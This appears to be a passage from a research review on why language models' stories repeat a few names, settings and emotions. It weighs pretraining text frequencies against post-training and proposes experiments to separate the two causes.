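Post-training can reverse a model's default when all of the data point the same way. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned models on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one reflecting individual freedom and the other loyalty to a group. They trained each model toward only one side. With SFT, the model soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about areas of life not covered in training, even when it had initially leaned the other way. DPO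 and RLHF also shifted the default, and the change carried over from multiple-choice questions to free-form answers.

This training used opinions about daily life rather than stories, and it was far more one-sided than a real SFT dataset. But together with the experiment on synthetic stories, the result shows that "cannot introduce" does not hold as a general rule. A consistent pattern in the data can override what the model learned in pretraining, though a rare conflicting example has little effect.

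### Keeping the variety of pretraining

If SFT copies both the skill and the narrow subject matter of its examples, it might be possible to take the first without the second. Springer and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They treat a story's probability as the result of two choices, what to write about (z) and how to write it:

P(story) = Σ R(z) × Q(story | z)

where the sum runs over every possible subject z. Ordinary SFT changes both R and Q. Their method aims to keep R, the spread of subjects, from pretraining and to take only Q from the SFT examples.

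1. Before pretraining, another model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and people. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
2. For SFT, the same labelling model tags every example answer. Training then uses the loss on the answer but leaves out the loss on the tags, so the examples do not directly teach the model which subjects to choose.
3. When a user makes a request, the model first writes tags and then an answer to match. The user sees only the answer.

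One of the resulting stories has tags for Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, while an ordinary SFT model began a story about a girl named Alice whose heart was as vast as the ocean.

Springer and colleagues measured variety by entropy, averaged over the eight labelled attributes. In their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method. The new method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. It closed about 73% of the gap for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 56% for the one with 1 billion. Models trained with the new method scored close to ordinary SFT models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

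The method needs both its own form of pretraining and the tags that come before the story. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model skipped the tags, entropy fell to 7.01. The 1-billion-parameter model reached 7.67 with the full method, 7.06 when it started from ordinary pretraining, and 6.64 with ordinary SFT. These results partly support Fortier and colleagues, who doubt that changes to post-training alone can solve the problem.

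The result is strong evidence that the variety from pretraining is worth preserving and that useful assistants don't have to lose it. How human readers would judge the difference is less certain. The same model wrote the tags and later labelled the stories, so the measure may favour the kinds of variety that the tags describe. The eight attributes also did not include emotion.

### "Latent in the base model" and "caused by post-training"

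These two descriptions sound like rivals, but both can be true of the same model. A base model has learned to continue many kinds of document. Its answer to a request depends on which kinds the request could belong to:

p(answer | request) = Σ p(kind | request) × p(answer | request, kind)

Suppose a base model uses a river in 87% of the metaphors it writes as an assistant and in 10% of all others. If it treats a plain sentence about time as an assistant's text in only 5% of samples, about 14% of its answers use a river. SFT could then raise that share to 87% by teaching the model to write as an assistant every time. The habit was already in the base model, since the rate for text written as an assistant was 87% before and after SFT. Post-training would still have caused the narrowing that users see, because without it only about one answer in seven would use a river.

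SFT could also change what the model writes as an assistant, replacing old favourites with new ones. The metaphors suggest that SFT does both. After SFT, the Llama model kept its favourite images for time and doubt, but its favourites for nostalgia, language and hope differed from those that the assistant's greeting had brought out. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may hold several sets of favourites, and that different prompts or training data bring out different sets. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, because almost any ordinary image could count as one the base model already held.

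The two views disagree about remedies. If the sameness comes mainly from pretraining, SFT on varied stories should still produce an assistant with a few strong favourites. If it comes mainly from the SFT data, varied stories should remove most of it. The experiment with 5, 14 or 48 topics favours the second prediction, but its stories were simple and synthetic, and its training set was about 200 times as large as the metaphor experiment's.

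### Assistant writing in pretraining data

Calling a habit "latent in the base model" also leaves open where it began, because the base model may have learned it from assistants' writing. People have posted large amounts of such writing on the web since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and developers pretrain models on web text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out assistants' writing in the training data of recent base models like Llama. It compares davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which contains no fallout.

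Developers sometimes add assistant-style text on purpose, as in Olmo 3's midtraining. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 converged on its most frequent outputs with less prompting than the other two base models, and suggest that it may have been trained on more such text.

Assistant-written text in the pretraining data could undermine the metaphor experiment as evidence about pretraining in general. Few documents contain "Sure! Happy to help." followed by a metaphor, and many of those that do may come from assistants. A base model trained on thousands of ChatGPT's metaphors would correctly predict another river metaphor after that opening. It would have learned this preference in pretraining, but the preference would originate in the post-training of an earlier model. A base model trained only on human writing might not favor river metaphors.

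Old human clichés can also explain the comparisons of time to a river or a thief, which people made long before computers. Borrowing from earlier assistants is a more natural explanation for names like Elara, which are rare in human fiction. Whatever Olmo's base model absorbed, its stories still had an effective number of 6.9. Assistant text in pretraining has evidently not made base models narrow in general, though they may have learned from it how a narrow assistant writes.

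The distinction affects the argument about stock emotions, which depends on how often people write about love and grief. If a base model's sentimental stories imitate earlier assistants, the frequency of such stories in the corpus is weak evidence of how often people write them.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate these causes, researchers would need to control both the pretraining text and the SFT data. They could pretrain one model on human writing from before 2022 and another on the same text with a few percent replaced by assistants' writing. They could then fine-tune some copies of each model on stories by many different people, and other copies on the same number of stories by an assistant, with both sets written in response to the same requests. Every model would write a thousand or more stories from the prompt "Write a story", and the researchers would count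 the settings, names, plots and main emotions. "Narrow" in the table means clearly less varied than the human stories in the SFT data.

| Main source of the narrowing | Human pretraining text, human SFT stories | Some assistant pretraining text, human SFT stories | Human pretraining text, assistant SFT stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token pretraining on any large corpus | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
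| Assistant writing in the pretraining text | Varied | Narrow | Varied |
| Narrow SFT data | Varied | Varied | Narrow |
| Preference training | Varied until preference training | Varied until preference training | Varied until preference training |

The first column of results is the most informative. If a model learned from varied human stories, had never seen an assistant's writing, and still wrote about a few settings and feelings, pretraining would be the likely cause. Training each model afterwards on the preferences of human judges would show how much that stage narrows the output when earlier stages have not already done so. More than one stage probably contributes, so the sizes of the differences would matter more than the labels in the table.

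Such an experiment is feasible at a modest scale, since Springer and colleagues pretrained their largest model from scratch on 50 billion tokens. A model trained on almost no modern text already exists. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They filtered out modern additions to the scanned books, such as library stamps, but acknowledge that removing every trace is difficult. They released a base version and two versions instruction-tuned on example answers from documents of the same period. They tested the model's knowledge and its ignorance of later events, but not the variety of its writing.

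An easy first step would be to generate a few thousand stories with the base and instruction-tuned versions of TypewriterLM. If an instruction-tuned version kept repeating a handful of plots and the base version did not, text by modern assistants in the pretraining data would be unlikely to be the reason. However, the SFT data have some modern influence, because Claude wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples and language models helped choose which examples to keep. Nearly 98% of the pretraining text comes from one collection of library books, so the stories should be compared with fiction from those books rather than with modern stories.

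## Whether frequency in the training text predicts what recurs

If the frequency argument is right, topics common in the training text should be common in the output. Names and settings are the easiest to check because a program can count them, and the best-known examples clearly contradict this prediction. Lighthouses and men called Elias are rare in published novels, in amateur fiction and even in the training data of a model that keeps writing about them. But these counts measure how often a word appears overall, while next-token prediction teaches a model how often it appears in a particular context, and the two can differ greatly.

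### Eleven words in 88% of the stories

Hamilton and Mimno had a small model list the first names, settings and professions in each of their 20,000 stories. They kept words that at least two of the four story-writing models used, then looked for the point where adding another word covered few additional stories. This left 11 words, and 88.3% of the stories contain at least one of them. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six are professions, such as clockmaker and librarian, and each appears in less than 7%. More than half of the stories by Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

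The table compares how often some of these words occur in generated text, in human fiction, and in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models with public data. The human fiction consists of 2,700 novels in English from 2007 to 2021. All figures are occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Olmo 3 pretraining fiction | Olmo 3 post-training fiction |
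|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels, while "mayor" is only 7 times as common. Amateur fiction doesn't explain the difference either. Only 235 of 272,600 human stories from the Reddit writing forum (0.09%) mention a lighthouse, and a generated story is nearly 600 times as likely to mention one. The two sets are similar in length, with the human stories averaging about 670 words and the generated ones 640.

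The 88.3% figure is harder to judge because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in generated stories. Human writers also favour certain names, settings and professions, so the right comparison is the share of human stories that contain at least one of the 11 that human writers use most. They did not report this share, which is surely much lower than 88%.

The four models also have less in common than the combined figures suggest. "Elias" occurs 10,752 times per million words in the stories by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 9 times in those by Claude. "Mara" comes almost entirely from GPT-5.4-Mini, and "Elara" from Olmo. Lighthouses and keepers are common in all four. An explanation for the names therefore has to allow for differences between developers, while an explanation for the lighthouses has to apply to all of them.

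### The lighthouse stories in Olmo's training data

Only about 3,000 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data (3.8%) contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

If Olmo had copied the overall proportions of these stories, at most about one in ten of its own stories would contain one of the words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the pretraining or post-training data cannot explain the pattern.

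The rising shares are weaker evidence against preference training than they look. DPO learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If 8% of the rejected stories also contain these words, DPO would do little to favour them, but if only 2% do, it would tend to make them more common. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts, so a count of stories in the dataset is even weaker evidence of what the training rewarded.

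The frequencies of the three names give a hint about their source. The figure of 2,428 for "Elias" combines four models, so it is better here to compare Olmo's stories with its own training data.

| Name | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |

Olmo's preferences among the three names follow their order in the post-training fiction, with larger gaps, and reverse their order in the pretraining fiction. "Elara" is twice as common as "Elias" in the post-training fiction and seven times as common in Olmo's stories. Raising the post-training rates to a power of about 2.7 reproduces both gaps in the table fairly well, as one would expect if post-training supplied the names and some later process exaggerated the differences between them. But three names would fall into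 the right order by chance one time in six, and the pattern does not hold for professions. Mayors are nearly three times as common as keepers in the post-training fiction, yet Olmo wrote "keeper" more than twice as often as "mayor". The lighthouse itself is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction as in the pretraining fiction.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate about another explanation, which they leave to future work. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about characters from Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some of it is crude or sexual. If post-training teaches a model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, the gentle lighthouse stories might be among the few safe examples left. This could contribute, but it is implausible as a full explanation. To raise the share of stories with one of the 11 words from 3.8% to 88.3%, avoidance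 alone would have to eliminate about 99.5% of the other stories, and presumably far more than 0.5% of them are harmless.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the study as having traced the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno found where the words occur in Olmo's data, but did not show that those stories caused the pattern. Showing that would require repeating Olmo's post-training without the 3,000 stories and checking whether the lighthouses disappear. Sending the same five requests to Olmo's public checkpoints would take less compute, and Hamilton and Mimno tested only the finished model. They also report no separate count for the midtraining data, which could be another source.

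### Banned names and their replacements

If models picked names by how frequent they are in the training text, banning their favourites should bring up the next most common names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried this with 20 models, which wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each including five given objects. They measured repetition as the chance that two named characters, drawn at random from one model's stories, share a name. Without any intervention, this chance averaged 7.3%.

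In one condition, the researchers gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Total repetition fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, a drop of more than three quarters. Repetition of the banned names almost vanished, but repetition of other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma 3 27B switched to Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B seldom named its characters until it received the list, and then it called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. The researchers compare this to squeezing a balloon and write that the new names "concentrate just as heavily", though their figures show a smaller effect than that.

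The replacement names are more informative than the totals. They include Hemlock and Zorvath, which are not the next most common names in fiction. Under the ban, the share of characters with a first name found in official birth records fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. However, a prompt that lists 20 forbidden names may read like a request for originality, and such a request probably leads human writers to stranger names too.

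Even without a ban, a name's real-world popularity predicted poorly how often it appeared in the stories. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the generated stories were among the five most frequent in the birth records. In French, the two lists shared one name, Leo, which went to 16.6% of generated characters and 0.7% of babies.

Favourites also change faster than human writing on the web does. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked successive models for biographies of invented experts, using 30 prompts per model. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in only 6% from Sonnet 4.6, two Sonnet releases later. They believe that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the habit, but any change in the post-training data could have had the same effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured a different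 name, Aris Thorne, which appeared in 93% of its answers.

Nobody has established where these names come from. Brzozowski and Chung review several guesses, including a set of science fiction book descriptions that mentions "Dr. Thorne" 204 times, and two video game characters, Lilian Voss and Elara Dorne, whose names might have merged into Elara Voss, a name OpenAI's models often use. They also found that the names are spreading. On Zenodo, a public archive for research, 1,655 records are attributed to two journals that do not exist, and the most frequent author is Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. A name may therefore be frequent in a corpus collected today because models were already generating it often.

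### Overall frequency and frequency in context

A rare word can be the most probable one in the right context. Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of frequency are related:

P(story | request) = P(request | story) × P(story) / P(request)

P(story) is how common a kind of story is overall, which is roughly what the counts above measure. P(request | story) is the share of those stories that answer a particular request. Suppose that 0.5% of the stories in a training set feature a lighthouse, and that half of these answer a bare "Write a story". The other 99.5% are mostly fan fiction, and only one in 400 of them answers a bare request, because people who want fan fiction name the characters. Lighthouse stories that answer a bare request then make up 0.25% of the set, and other stories that answer one make up 0.249%. A model that reproduced these proportions perfectly would put a lighthouse in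 about half of its answers to "Write a story", even though only 0.5% of the stories in the set feature one.

Something like this could be true of Olmo. Three quarters of its post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of those contain any of the 11 words. In a set of 1,650 stories written to satisfy several instructions at once, the share is 20.4%. The share evidently depends heavily on the kind of request, though no large source comes near 88%. Hamilton and Mimno did not sort the stories by how much their requests specified, so their result rules out that Olmo copies overall frequencies, but not that it copies the frequencies in stories written for open requests.

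Studies of single words show that models learn a word's overall frequency first, then its frequency in context. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, a model's probability for a word closely followed the word's frequency in the corpus. Later it followed how often the word came after the preceding word, then after the preceding two words, and so on up to four. The larger models moved further from overall frequency than the smaller ones.

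All of the models still gave common words more probability than the four preceding words justified. Most sequences of four words are rare, so counts of what follows them are unreliable, and a good predictor should rely partly on how common each word is in general. The models also had more than four words of context to use. The result therefore does not necessarily show that next-token prediction exaggerates what is common.

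*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) separated the two kinds of frequency more clearly. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but avoid "donated the library the books". A model might avoid the second form because "donate" is a frequent verb that never appears in it, or because people use the first form in that situation. The study compared 20 verbs that have a standard alternative of this kind with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. In Llama 2 7B, the unusual form lowered the probability of each word about fivefold on average for the first group and less than twofold for the second. Overall verb frequency therefore can't explain the difference.

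Overall frequency matters more when the context gives few clues, as Liu and colleagues found with their vaguer prompts. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, a 2026 study of the senses of "may" and "must", found that models' preferences followed the frequency of each sense only when the sentence left the meaning unclear.

### Where corpus frequency does predict the output

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used Bayes' rule in *Embers of Autoregression* to predict when frequency would affect a model's answers. If the input leaves any doubt about the right output, the model should lean toward outputs that are more probable in general. They expected this even in tasks with a single correct answer, because no model is completely certain.

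One task was a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it got 97% right for ordinary sentences and 53% for improbable ones. Its mistakes were often fluent. In a rarer version of the cipher, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

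Training on reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, unless the researchers made the tasks harder.

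These experiments show a pull toward plausible sentences, but they don't show a pull toward common subjects. The least probable answers were scrambled strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" A sentence about relief mixed with shame is plausible English, so the cipher results give little evidence about whether a model would avoid it.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of cause because the researchers changed the frequencies in the training text. They trained small models from scratch and, throughout training, asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early on, the models tended to choose whichever country the text had mentioned more often. Later they tended to choose the country in a particular position in the question, and given enough relevant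 examples, they finally learned to compare the areas. When the researchers selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. The selection also changed what the text was about, so frequency may not be the only cause.

The same order appeared in Olmo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the first public checkpoint of the largest one, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. By the end of pretraining, other strategies had mostly replaced it. In the small models, some bias toward frequent names remained late in training. A model seems to rely on frequency until it learns a better strategy, which may not exist for an open request.

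The closest parallel to fiction is a study of how a model describes people. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had an earlier Olmo model continue sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. My neighbor is probably wearing", for 110 cultures. They then searched the model's pretraining text for every garment and dish it named. Generic items that turned up for at least half the cultures, such as jeans, shirts and chicken, accounted for 91% of the answers about clothing and 79% of those about food. Almost all the generic garments were at least 1,000 times as frequent in the corpus as the garments tied to one culture. The model also tended to name the more frequent generic items for more cultures, with correlations of 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food.

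This resembles the claim about stock emotions, with jeans corresponding to grief and the kimono to a particular mixed feeling. It is the best available evidence that something common everywhere can replace something specific, even when the prompt calls for the specific thing. But it doesn't show exaggeration, because the study compared the answers with how common each item is in the whole corpus, not with what people write after such a sentence. Most people in Japan wear shirts on most days, and a writer who continued that sentence might well choose one.

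Frequency in pretraining text therefore predicts some ordinary defaults but not the most conspicuous ones. The word "light", which Matthews and Hamilton found in over 40% of every model's poems, may be an ordinary default, but the name Elara can't be. A model that defaulted to common names would call its characters Thomas or Sarah. The models that Hamilton and Mimno tested did so in some stories, but they used Elias much more often. Stock emotions could belong with either group. Love and grief are far more common in human fiction than the name Elara, so frequency may still predict stock emotions even though it doesn't explain the names.

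### A count that would settle the matter for emotions

The missing evidence is a count of emotions in context. Olmo 3 is the obvious model to use, because its data and its checkpoints are both public. Researchers would need three sets of stories:

- a random sample of all the fiction in the pretraining data
- the stories in the pretraining and SFT data that follow an open request or prompt, with no emotion, character or plot specified
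- stories that each checkpoint writes in response to similar requests, at temperature 1 with no tokens cut off

Readers who didn't know where a story came from would then name the main emotion of the whole story, rather than of single sentences. They would record each mixed emotion as its own category instead of counting it under its strongest part. A model could do most of the labelling if it agreed well enough with the readers, including on mixed emotions. The sets would have to be large, because an emotion that dominates 0.2% of stories would appear about twice in a sample of 1,000, which is too few to measure, and about 20 times in a sample of 10,000.

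The shares could then be compared with a simple formula:

share in the output ∝ (share in the training stories)^k

If k is 1, the model reproduces the training frequencies. If k is above 1, it exaggerates whatever is common, and if k is near 0, frequency doesn't predict the output. Suppose grief is the main emotion in 10% of the training stories and relief mixed with shame is the main emotion in 0.2%, a ratio of 50 to 1. A k of 1 would keep that ratio in the output, while a k of 1.5 would raise it to 50^1.5, or about 350 to 1.

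Researchers should estimate k twice, once with the shares in all fiction and once with the shares in text that follows open requests. If the base model's k is close to 1 for text after open requests, pretraining copies frequencies in context, as expected mathematically. If k then rises after SFT or DPO, post-training has sharpened the distribution. For DPO, the count should cover both rejected and preferred stories, to show whether the preferences favoured stock emotions. No existing count has tested the premise that broad emotions are more common in fiction than all mixed emotions combined, but researchers could do so with the same labels. Stories from after 2022 need a separate count because assistants may have written some of them.

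A correlation could still have other causes, so the last step would be to change the frequencies, as Chan and colleagues did with countries. Researchers could train two small models on the same stories and change only which ones follow an open request. Those stories would be mostly about love and grief in one training set and mostly about mixed feelings in the other, but overall frequencies would be identical. If the two models still wrote about the same emotions when asked for a story, overall frequency would matter more than context, and the simple form of the frequency argument would be right.
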